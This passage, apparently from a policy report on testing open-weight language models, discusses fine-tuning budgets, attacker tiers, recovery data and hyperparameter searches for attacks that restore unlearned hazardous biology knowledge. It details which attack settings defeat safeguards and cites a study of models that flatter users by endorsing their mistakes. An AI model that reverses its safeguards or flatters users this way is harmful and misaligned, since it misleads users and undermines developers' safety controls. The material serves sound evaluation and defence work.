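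| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| FLOP | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.14 × 10²² | 0.055% |
| Chip-hours, if 17 hours covers one attack | 34 | 15,632 | 0.22% |
| Chip-hours, if 17 hours covers all four | 8.5 | 15,632 | 0.054% |

The attack used 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, although its step count makes it look like a substantial second training run. The two measures differ because each pretraining step processed about 4.2 million tokens, and the whole attack contained only as much text as 73 of those steps.

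Tokens are the best of these units for a tester, since two laboratories that use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can get identical counts. But a token count doesn't distinguish repeated text from fresh text. The 305 million tokens were about 152 million read twice, and a second reading may improve a model less than fresh text would. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the model, and a model with ten times as many weights needs roughly ten times as much computation per token.

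FLOP counts take model size into account, but they also depend on the software. The usual formula is six operations per weight per token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 in pretraining, largely because their software saved memory by recalculating intermediate results. Their attack used 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP under the usual formula and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ with the measured figure, although the model would learn the same thing either way. An attacker with less efficient software would use up a FLOP budget sooner and look weaker.

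The chip-hours are uncertain because *Deep Ignorance* reports that "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, without saying whether that means each attack or all four together. At the speed the team measured in pretraining, one attack would have needed about 9 hours on a single chip. That fits 17 hours for all four, since the H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100 chips used for pretraining. But fine-tuning on two chips could easily have run at a quarter of the efficiency, which would fit 17 hours for each attack.

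At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, one attack cost between $26 and $102, compared with about $47,000 for the pretraining run. Each further trial in a hyperparameter search costs the same again, so 50 trials would cost between $1,300 and $5,100. Labor would probably cost more. An engineer paid $100 an hour who spends two weeks collecting papers, writing scripts and checking results costs $8,000. A rule that capped only spending on computation would leave out most of the cost of an attack.

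A regulator's rule for laboratories should state the fine-tuning budget in tokens and fix the tokenizer, batch size and passage length, so that a second laboratory can repeat the run. The regulator should justify the number of tokens in terms of money and staff time, because these limit an attacker.

### Moving a budget to a larger model

To make a test of a much larger model as demanding as the *Deep Ignorance* attack, a regulator might set the fine-tuning budget at the same share of pretraining tokens, 0.055 per cent. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 8.3 billion tokens.

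At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, that attack would take about 2,400 chip-hours, or $7,200 at the assumed price, which a small company could afford. Finding enough text would be harder. The whole WMDP-Bio forget set is about 152 million tokens, so the tester would have to train on it 55 times or find some 1.3 million papers as long as those in the set. Keeping the budget at 305 million tokens would take about 90 chip-hours and cost less than $300.

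The two rules differ by a factor of 27, and the experiments of Rathi and Radford help in choosing between them. They fine-tuned each model until it reached parity, without setting a budget in advance. Each step used 40,960 tokens, and the learning rate stayed constant. They tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 on each model. The rates that worked fastest lay between 0.0003 and 0.001 and did not vary consistently with model size. The model with 521 million weights had the lowest, and those with 224 million and 1.03 billion shared the highest. A tester could not have inferred the right rate for one size from the results at another.

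Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to reach parity. As model size increased, this share fell faster for the models treated with RMU than for the filtered models. The RMU models started with a much higher medical loss, but it dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

A budget set as a constant share of pretraining becomes more generous to the attacker as models grow. At some size, it would let even a model that never saw the hazardous data reach parity, and every candidate would fail. A constant number of tokens fits the experiments better. *DETER*'s filtered models needed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens at every size, although the largest had nine times as many weights as the smallest. But a constant number can also mislead, because an unlearned model that resists the attack at one size may regain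 the capability within the same budget at a larger size. The tester therefore has to attack the full-size candidate.

Running every model to parity avoids these problems, but the test needs a stopping point because some models may take very long to get there. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up with the baseline when the attack stopped at 305 million tokens. The tester could base the stopping point on the reference model. If the reference model reaches parity after 10 million tokens and the rule requires a recovery ratio of at least 0.5, the tester needs to run the candidate for only 5 million tokens. The candidate fails if it reaches parity by then, and otherwise its ratio must be above 0.5. The tester needs an outside limit only if the reference model never reaches parity, and the regulator has to justify that limit by what attackers can do.

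### The attacker the budget assumes

When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace and colleagues based their tests on a hypothetical attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this attacker as technically skilled, with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a large supply of computing. The team acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own tools. For biology, they gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in a coding environment.

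The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model might have raised biological capability slightly compared with other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release the weights.

A test with this kind of budget measures how dangerous the model becomes when someone competent tries to make it as harmful as possible, which is what a regulator most wants to know about an open release. It is also hard for anyone else to check. O'Brien and colleagues, who list the settings of other published attacks, note that OpenAI reported no number of examples, batch size or steps. Even if it had, the figures would not translate easily into a token budget. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training text, so generating attempts can take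 more compute than learning from them. The result also depends on the skill of OpenAI's staff and on training software that few outside laboratories could match. And because the test measures only what the model can do at the end, without a reference model for comparison, it cannot show whether the capability was hidden or newly taught.

Security certification offers a more systematic way to describe attackers. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing products such as smart cards and firewalls, laboratories score each successful attack on five factors: the time it took and the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access and equipment. An attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes one to two months scores 7. A layman scores 0 for expertise, a proficient person 3 and an expert 6. Standard equipment scores 0 and specialised equipment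 4.

A total below 10 means that an attacker of basic ability could succeed. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24). A developer's claim that a product resists moderate attackers fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores below 20.

The longest published attack on a filtered model scores 7 on this scale, in the lowest band of difficulty. Inside knowledge and access score 0 because the weights are public. A proficient engineer scores 3, two data-centre chips count at most as specialised equipment, which scores 4, and a run that finishes within a day adds nothing. If the attacker also spent two months preparing the data and testing settings, that would add 7 points, more than the chips and the run combined, and raise the total to 14, which is moderate.

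The scale would need changes before a regulator could use it for AI models. It has no separate factor for the amount of computation, so a team that rents two chips might score the same as one that rents two thousand. It also assumes that each attacker has to do some work, but with open weights, one skilled group can restore the capability and publish the result, and others then only need to download it. The tier for an open release should therefore match the strongest group that might share its work, even if most people who would misuse the model are amateurs.

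The three tiers are based roughly on published attacks. The computing figures come from the calculations above, except for Che and colleagues' longest run, which would take about a minute on one chip at the same speed. The staffing levels are a judgement.

| Attacker | Published attack of this kind | Text per run | Computing per run | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Che and colleagues | up to 0.4 million tokens | about a minute on one chip | one person with existing scripts |
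| Small skilled team | O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million tokens | 9 to 34 chip-hours | one or two engineers for some weeks |
| Well-resourced organisation | Wallace and colleagues | not comparable | not published | a specialist team with its own training software |

The lowest tier is useful even for a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Che and colleagues compared their fine-tuning attacks with five kinds of prompt attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own prompt attack, which the defences' developers had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A few minutes of fine-tuning can therefore be used to estimate how much capability a clever prompt might recover, and the estimate will usually be high enough. This is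 not guaranteed, since the Institute's prompt attack did better on five models and all 65 derived from the same original.

The middle tier seems the natural minimum for a developer who lets customers fine-tune a private model. An open release calls for the highest tier, but a regulator who wants a repeatable test will probably have to run the middle tier under fixed rules and treat the developer's own worst-case attack as separate evidence.

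### Many budgets in one run

Whatever tier the regulator chooses, reporting a result at only one budget discards most of the information the run could provide. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents a testing framework built around this point and notes that most studies measure a model only before and after an attack. Such studies can't distinguish a model that resists for 400 steps and then fails from one that fails at step 50, although the first is much harder to attack.

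*TamperTest* fine-tunes all of a model's weights for 500 steps, at most about 8.2 million tokens, and tests the model at the start and after every 100 steps. At each point t, the framework computes two scores. Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their product is the tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

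The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under the curve of this score over the whole attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they amount to an average over the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the safety and capability scores at each point, then add up the products. Adding up safety and capability separately would let a model score well by being safe early and capable late, without ever being both at once.

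Unlike an endpoint score, the integral depends on when a model's safety drops. Suppose two models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and the safety of each starts at 0.75 (chance on WMDP-Bio) and later drops to 0.3. The product of the two scores then falls from 0.45 to 0.18. If the drop comes at step 400 for one model and step 50 for the other, the integrals over 500 steps are 0.40 and 0.21. An endpoint test would score both at 0.18.

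The integral still depends on the budget. Both models score 0.45 if the tester stops at 50 steps, and they score almost the same, 0.20 and 0.18, if the tester runs for 5,000. The spacing of the tests also matters. With a measurement every 100 steps, a model that loses its protection at step 2 gets the same score as one that loses it at step 90. Most of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues attacked lost their protection within 16 steps, so a tester who wants to tell weak safeguards apart needs closely spaced early measurements, for example after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps and so on. The same doubling pattern suits the token axis of a recovery curve.

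Dahlgren and Muhamed's results for 11 models show that a single score can combine the effects of tamper protection, the underlying model and the test settings. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no protection against tampering. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, hardly better than the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B at 0.316. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the unprotected Llama model's score by 0.022, about four times the gap between the two Llama models. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that the ranking of models is stable across settings. This holds for the widest differences, but the data cannot show which of the two Llama models ranks higher.

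The lowest score went to a model protected by tamper attack resistance, at 0.145 in the paper's ranking and 0.161 in its text. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered about 8 per cent of the biology questions correctly, far below chance. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, as its capability of 0.144 confirms. Multiplying safety by capability handles this case well, because a broken model scores low despite its high safety. It works badly for a weak model that never learned much biology. Such a model gets a high safety score without any safeguard, and the integral does not compare it with a reference model.

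For a capability-recovery test, the curve of score against fine-tuning budget is more useful than the area under it. *TamperTest* found that models sometimes partly recovered during an attack instead of getting steadily worse. Some of this may be chance, since each test used only 100 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50 per cent a standard error of about 5 points. Either way, an attacker could keep the best copy saved during the attack, so the tester should record the highest biology score so far at each budget, counting only copies that have kept their general ability.

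### Revising the budget as computing gets cheaper

A token budget that matches what a small team can afford today will fall behind as chips improve. Suppose the price of computation halves every two and a half years. At the assumed price, a team with $10,000 can rent about 3,300 chip-hours now and could rent the equivalent of about 13,000 in five years. A budget fixed in tokens or FLOP would then cover a quarter of what the team could afford. A budget set in money keeps pace, but the laboratory has to convert it into tokens at each revision using a published price, or two laboratories will run different tests.

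For open weights, the budget should reflect future prices, because an attacker who has a copy can wait for cheaper chips. If a regulator wants the result to hold for ten years, the same assumption means multiplying the budget by 16, from 305 million tokens to about 4.9 billion. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, that would still cost no more than about $1,600 per run at the assumed price, although suitable text might run out first.

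Better attack methods can weaken a safeguard even when chip prices don't change, so a price index would not reflect a new method that restores a capability with a tenth of the tokens. The regulator could keep a small set of positive controls and, whenever researchers publish a stronger attack, measure how many tokens it needs to bring them to parity. If the new attack needs far fewer tokens than the official one, the official one is out of date.

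Long recovery curves make it easier to revise the budget. If the tester fine-tuned a candidate well beyond the official budget and kept the measurements, the regulator can determine the verdict at any larger budget the curve covers without another run. A better attack method requires a new run, because the old curve shows only what the old method could recover.

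## Choosing the fine-tuning data

The fine-tuning budget limits how much text the tester may use, but what the result shows depends on the subject of that text. If a model scores higher on virology questions after fine-tuning on virology papers, it may have recovered the answers or learned them from the papers. If its score rises after fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles about cathedrals, it must have held the answers already, because those articles don't contain them.

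Testers can fine-tune a model on text that contains the tested facts to measure how fast it learns them, but they need a reference model to judge whether that is suspiciously fast. If they fine-tune on text without those facts, they measure whether the model already had the knowledge. Regulators have reasons to use both tests. The first is the better guide to risk, because someone who wants to restore a capability in an open model will use the most relevant text they can find. Testers need the second to check a developer's claim that it removed the knowledge, because the model can't learn the tested facts from the fine-tuning data.

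### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to use relevant data without teaching the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, a model trained on the world's texts would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if it erases that difference, so that nobody could tell from the final weights which year was the true one. Let θ be the weights after training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the true answer. The condition is then:

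I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and nobody can calculate I directly for a large network. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not give one another away.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
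3. Split them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Score it on V, and compare the score with the original model's after the same fine-tuning.

If the unlearning method only trained the model to withhold this kind of fact, fine-tuning on T should reverse that, and the answers to V should return too. If the method erased the answers to V, fine-tuning on T cannot restore them, because T does not contain them.

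Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a broad knowledge test, a reduced set of WMDP questions, and the birthdays of fictional people. Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain sentences stating the facts, whereas the attack and the scoring used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not do well by forgetting only one way of stating a fact. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted facts while keeping it good at predicting other text.

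The model had learned the first three sets of facts in pretraining. On those sets, unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other material regained at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy on V. Even after RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25 per cent, the attack recovered most of the withheld years.

The paper calls the 88 per cent a recovery rate. It compares accuracies, whereas the recovery ratio compares token counts, and a high recovery rate counts against the developer. The rate's floor is misleadingly high, because a model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 75 per cent after the fine-tuning and the candidate scores 66, the recovery rate is 88 per cent, but a model that only guessed would get 33 per cent. A regulator could subtract the 25 points of chance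 from both accuracies before dividing, which would give the candidate 82 per cent and the guessing model zero.

The method requires that fine-tuning on T not teach the model the answers to V, which is hard to ensure. The original WMDP questions include near-duplicates, such as two that ask about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and questions that test a skill, which a model could practise on one example and apply to the next. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by keyword, used software to find pairs with similar wording, and checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. Only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained, although most of the discarded ones were not duplicates. With 157 test questions and two runs, the uncertainty in each score is as much as 5.5 percentage points. A test restricted to biology would have even fewer questions.

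The best check on leakage is to run the same attack on a model that never knew the facts. With the invented birthdays, such a model reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy, a little above chance. For real biology, the check requires a reference model that never learned the tested facts.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the design cannot test skills. Training a model to write some programs makes it better at writing others, so no split of the exercises would separate recovery from learning. The attack could also miss facts that a developer had hidden separately in different parts of the network, because recovering some would not recover the rest.

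### Facts planted by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays gave a different result. They were not in any model's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then applied the unlearning methods. The attack still undid RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. That is close to the rate for a model never trained on the birthdays, which would be about 33 per cent if the original model scored 95 per cent.

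Fine-tuning may make relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse, whereas facts learned in pretraining seem harder to remove. The experiment used only one set of planted facts, so the size of the effect on others is unknown. But many evaluations of unlearning use fictional information because it is convenient and harmless. A developer who offered such results as proof could greatly overstate how well its method removes real virology knowledge.

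The same problem affects positive controls, which are models known to have a hidden capability. The obvious way to make one is to fine-tune a model on harmless facts and then suppress them. If the suppression erases the facts instead, there is nothing to recover, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the attack is too weak.

Deeb and Roger built a better control to stress-test their own method. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98 per cent correctly. Then they fixed the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, so the layers that had learned the birthdays could not change. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82 per cent. Fine-tuning on T brought the suppressed birthdays back to 83 per cent. A regulator could use the same procedure, though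 it is unclear how closely this artificial hiding resembles real unlearning.

A small flaw in the data reversed Deeb and Roger's finding about planted facts. In an early version of their paper, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack no longer recovered most of the birthdays from models treated with the two resistant methods.

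### Recovery from a few harmless passages

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, showed how little data an attack may need. They used LoRA to fine-tune each of three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on between 5 and 1,000 examples. One version was the publicly released RMU model. They made the other two themselves, one with negative preference optimization (NPO) and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method they used to teach the model to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in per cent.

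| Fine-tuning data | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 5 examples from the hazard-proxy papers | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| 10 examples from general biology | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The unprotected model scored 64.4, so ten examples of general biology restored almost all of the RMU model's score, and general ability fell by less than 2 points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

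The general biology examples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated are better described as adjacent science. They come from the collection of harmless papers that Li and colleagues assembled alongside the WMDP questions. That collection excludes the papers used to write the questions and any paper that matches a list of hazardous topics. The remaining papers are still about biology, and some might help with a biology test.

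The ten examples contained too little text to have taught the RMU model the answers it gained. Each had at most 1,024 tokens and the model read it three times, for a total of about 31,000 tokens, or a ten-thousandth of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Afterwards the model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, so each example would have had to teach it about 40 answers on subjects that the compilers had tried to exclude. This argument weakens as the amount of text grows, and it would not be safe to apply it to 1,000 examples without a reference model.

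A separate experiment supports the same conclusion without any training. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the RMU model with those of the original, found the directions in which they differed, and removed them while the RMU model answered. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7 per cent. The weights had not changed, so the knowledge must have been in them. The same method recovered less from the other two models, 45.1 per cent for NPO and 50.7 for DPO.

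Fine-tuning a model on harmless text can bring back what unlearning suppressed, which researchers call benign relearning. Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that small fine-tuning runs could reverse unlearning. Li and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem while developing their unlearning method, which is partly why they chose Wikipedia articles over general biology papers as its harmless text.

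Later work has not overturned these findings. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to mid-2026, mostly on methods that adjust a trained model's weights. They concluded that no family of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data, the standard they think hazardous knowledge requires. They also found that the usual benchmarks, including WMDP, measure suppression well but cannot certify removal against an attacker who retrains the model. The survey reports no new experiments, but its conclusion fits the evidence on data filtering, where choices made during pretraining gave more durable protection.

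### The relearning ladder

A tester who uses only one kind of fine-tuning data cannot tell what data an attacker would need. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) therefore attacked their models with three kinds and scored each attack on the same separate questions. They were trying to remove a behaviour, not knowledge. Their two open reasoning models, each with 32 billion weights, answered questions correctly when asked neutrally but endorsed a user's mistake when told to keep the user happy. The unlearning methods trained the models to answer honestly under that instruction too.

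The ladder has three rungs:

- **Exact data:** deceptive answers on which the researchers had performed the unlearning.
- **Unseen data:** deceptive answers to questions that no unlearning method had trained on.
- **Benign data:** the model's own honest answers to new, neutral questions on related subjects.

The attacks with exact and unseen data lasted ten steps, with one example per step, and the benign attack lasted 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models endorsed the user's mistake. The method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure.

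| Stage | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 | 63.1 |
| After unlearning | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Then 100 benign steps | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Then 10 exact examples | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| Then 10 unseen examples | 78.8 | 80.6 |

The last three rows all start from the unlearned model. The figures come from an automatic check for the false claim. When Tang and Khanna audited the flagged answers, they found lower figures of 52 per cent after fine-tuning on exact data and 61 to 69 per cent on unseen data, which still amount to a large recovery.

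An attacker evidently doesn't need the developer's own forget set, because ten fresh examples of the same behaviour worked about as well. Further training on harmless questions left the protection in place. For a regulator, the first result matters when the developer publishes the weights, and the second matters when the developer lets customers fine-tune a model for innocent purposes.

The exact and unseen data both consist of deceptive answers, so they could have taught the behaviour instead of recovering it. Tang and Khanna tried to measure this by giving the same ten examples to the original models and looking only at questions on which those models had stayed honest. The examples made QwQ-32B endorse the mistake on 44 per cent of these questions and the other model on 31 per cent. Teaching therefore explains part of the rise but probably not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because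 the original models had already resisted the pressure on those questions and may have been harder to persuade. A model that had never learned to flatter would be a fairer reference.

The benign result seems to conflict with the one in Łucki and colleagues, where ten harmless passages were enough. This is probably because honest answers reinforce the behaviour that the unlearning was meant to produce, whereas general biology papers make the model use knowledge close to what RMU had disrupted. The disruption does spread to neighbouring subjects. When Li and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr-7B, accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, although accuracy in college biology barely changed. A test for hazardous knowledge should therefore take its benign text from adjacent science, because text that merely repeats the safe behaviour would make almost any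 safeguard look durable.

### Comparing the sources

For dangerous biology, the tester can choose from four main sources of recovery data.

| Recovery data | What a recovered score shows | Risk of teaching the test answers | What to fix in each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-proxy corpus, such as the papers behind WMDP-Bio | How quickly the model gains or regains the subject | Very high | List of papers and the exact text extracted from them |
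| Held-out facts | The knowledge was in the weights, if the facts are independent | Moderate, through duplicates and linked facts | List of facts and the split between T and V |
| Adjacent science | The knowledge was probably in the weights, if a few passages suffice | Low for a few passages, higher for thousands | List of papers and the rules for excluding topics |
| Unrelated text, such as WikiText | The knowledge was in the weights | Almost none | The published collection |

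Fine-tuning on the hazard-proxy corpus is the strongest attack, but that corpus is also the most contaminated, because the question writers worked from the papers in it. The test is acceptable if the reference model is fine-tuned on the same papers, and useless otherwise. The cybersecurity corpus that Li and colleagues compiled is less closely tied to its questions. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "firmware extraction" and filtered the resulting passages with another language model. A second laboratory that repeated the search today would get different passages, so a regulator would have to distribute the files as well as the collection method.

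Fine-tuning on unrelated text carries almost no risk of teaching the model the answers, and in *Deep Ignorance* it revealed knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden. But a model that passes this test may still contain hidden knowledge, because unrelated text may not affect the mechanism that hides it.

These differences suggest starting with unrelated text and a few passages of adjacent science, then moving to held-out facts, and running the full hazard-proxy corpus last. If the capability returns at an early stage, the tester has evidence of suppression without needing a reference model. If it does not, the tester can learn how much effort a determined attacker would need only by fine-tuning both the candidate and the reference model on the hazard-proxy corpus. A regulator that wants the recovery ratio for every candidate will have to run that comparison anyway, but the earlier stages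 still help to explain a low ratio.

A low-compute stage can give a false alarm if fine-tuning improves the model's test-taking, as fine-tuning on false biology papers seems to have done in *Deep Ignorance*. Running the low-compute stages on any available model that lacks the knowledge would help expose this, even if that model is too small to serve as a full reference.

Versioning has to cover the test questions as well as the recovery data. The WMDP paper reports 1,520 biology questions, whereas Łucki and colleagues used 1,273. If the two sets differ in difficulty, scores on them are not comparable. Each laboratory should receive the same files, with a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered) for checking its copy. The regulator should also keep the finished list of held-out facts rather than rely on rebuilding it, because Deeb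 and Roger used a commercial OpenAI model to find near-duplicates, and the company could withdraw or change that model.

The specification should also fix the format of the data. Deeb and Roger recovered the most when they trained on the whole multiple-choice item (question, letter and answer) rather than the letter alone. Łucki and colleagues found that knowledge hidden in one format could appear in another. One of their DPO models, trained only on chat-formatted text, scored 28.7 per cent on WMDP-Bio in that format and 46.8 per cent without it. If one laboratory used the chat format and another used plain text, they could disagree about how much the model had lost before either began the attack.

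### Who may hold the hazardous data

All the biology data described so far is either harmless or a proxy for something worse. A test on truly hazardous material would be closer to what the regulator cares about, but somebody would have to collect that material in one place. Li and colleagues decided against this for WMDP because a public collection of sensitive information would help attackers.

Even their harmless proxy needed several rounds of screening. The team immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then assessed the collection against American export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technical information abroad. Developing all 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000. A regulator that commissions a new proxy every few years should expect to repeat most of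 this work. Laboratories in several countries could not share a more sensitive corpus without first settling the export question.

A successful attack produces a model that has regained the capability, so the fine-tuned model is dangerous as well as the corpus. This can happen even with harmless recovery data, because the knowledge was still in the weights. Whoever runs the test therefore needs to store the fine-tuned copies securely, record who used them and set a date for deleting them. These precautions matter a great deal for a private model, but less if the developer has already published the weights, because anyone could repeat the attack.

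A harmless proxy seems good enough to expose suppression. Evidence from Deeb and Roger and Łucki and colleagues suggests that current methods hide a whole subject at once, so training on harmless parts of it unlocks the rest. A proxy is less convincing as evidence that a capability is absent, because a developer's filter may have removed the proxy's published topics but missed a more dangerous topic that the proxy deliberately leaves out.

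The similar scores on the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld are only partly reassuring here. The comparison covered one unlearning method and no fine-tuning attacks, so it does not show that hazardous knowledge returns at the same rate as the proxy.

Because T and V are separate, the laboratory could find out without assembling a hazardous training corpus. It would fine-tune the candidate on the public proxy and then test it on a small private set of hazardous questions. It would need to guard a list of questions instead of thousands of documents, and keeping the list secret would also stop developers from training towards it. With 122 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the test could detect a 30-point recovery like the one in the RMU experiment, but not a 5-point one.

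A government institute with security-cleared staff is the natural choice to hold such a list. Commercial laboratories could run the proxy stages and send the fine-tuned weights to the institute for the final score. Li and colleagues propose a similar division for access to models, in which ordinary users get the unlearned version and researchers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use the full one. The developer already holds the candidate and may hold hazardous data from its own safety work, so it could run the hazardous test with the least transfer of dangerous material. But it would then be testing its own model, so the institute would at least need to choose the questions and watch the run.

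## Specifying the hyperparameter search

Once a regulator has fixed the recovery data and the number of tokens, the tester still has to choose the training hyperparameters. The learning rate matters most, and a rate that suits one model can fail on another. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates. The table covers four of the protections and three of the rates. Each cell gives the WMDP-Bio accuracy the attack reached, in per cent, and the number of steps it took.

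| Protection | Before the attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of language memory | 20.4 | 60.7 (120 steps) | 63.5 (33) | 67.1 (20) |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1 | 59.5 (300) | 60.9 (33) | 64.3 (23) |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 (510) | 62.5 (40) | 65.1 (23) |
| Tamper attack resistance | 29.0 | 30.7 (510) | 60.9 (126) | 61.8 (66) |

Each run seems to have been limited to 510 steps. A tester who used only the lowest rate would report that resistance to tamper attacks had held, even though a rate five times higher defeated it in 126 steps.

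Too high a learning rate can mislead in the same way. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a "locked" model, whose weights the developer has altered to hinder further training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the original model trained normally, but the locked one diverged, meaning that its loss grew out of control. A tester who reused the original model's rate would break the locked model without recovering any capability, and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

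A long training step overshoots if the slope of the loss changes sharply over a short distance. The longest safe step is roughly 1/L, where L measures the sharpest change of slope. A model with a larger L needs a lower learning rate and therefore more steps.

A developer can raise L on purpose. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built SpecDef, a method that enlarges some of the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs, then adds a layer that cancels the change. The model's answers stay the same, but further training is stable only at learning rates too low to be useful. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. The team also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model somewhat larger, but the treated model would still pass a test that uses one fixed recipe.

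### TamperBench's protocol

The alternative is to search for the best settings separately for each model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added protection.

The tests used nine attacks. Three trained the model on harmful answers, one by adjusting all the weights, one by using LoRA, and one by using answers in another language. Three more were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches a model to comply when a request contains a certain phrase or framing. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, to imitate a customer who damages the safeguards by accident. The last disturbed the model's internal representations as it answered, without changing the weights.

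For each model and attack, the procedure was:

1. Score the untouched model for harmfulness and general ability. Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. General ability is accuracy on 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.
2. Choose a setting from the search space. In one version of the paper this covers learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, six run lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, two learning-rate schedules, three prompt formats and, for LoRA, four sizes of the added weights.
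3. Run the attack with that setting and score the result on both tests.
4. Repeat until there are 40 trials. Optuna, an open-source search program, uses the results so far to propose settings likely to raise the harmfulness score.
5. Discard every trial that cost the model more than 10 per cent of its MMLU-Pro accuracy.
6. Report the most harmful of the remaining trials.

Hossain and colleagues did not run a hyperparameter search for the attack on internal representations, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. The other eight attacks still required 320 trials per model.

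All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Their worst-case harmfulness scores were above 0.68, and above 0.77 for models with more than a billion weights. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack, although only 2 per cent of its training examples were harmful. LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the models, and it takes less computation.

The search changed how effective the protections appeared. One protection, Triplet, cut the average score across the malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01, so a tester who tried one mediocre attack might have thought it effective. Tamper attack resistance cut the worst-case score by 0.21, but the model protected this way scored only about 16 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 44 per cent for the unprotected model.

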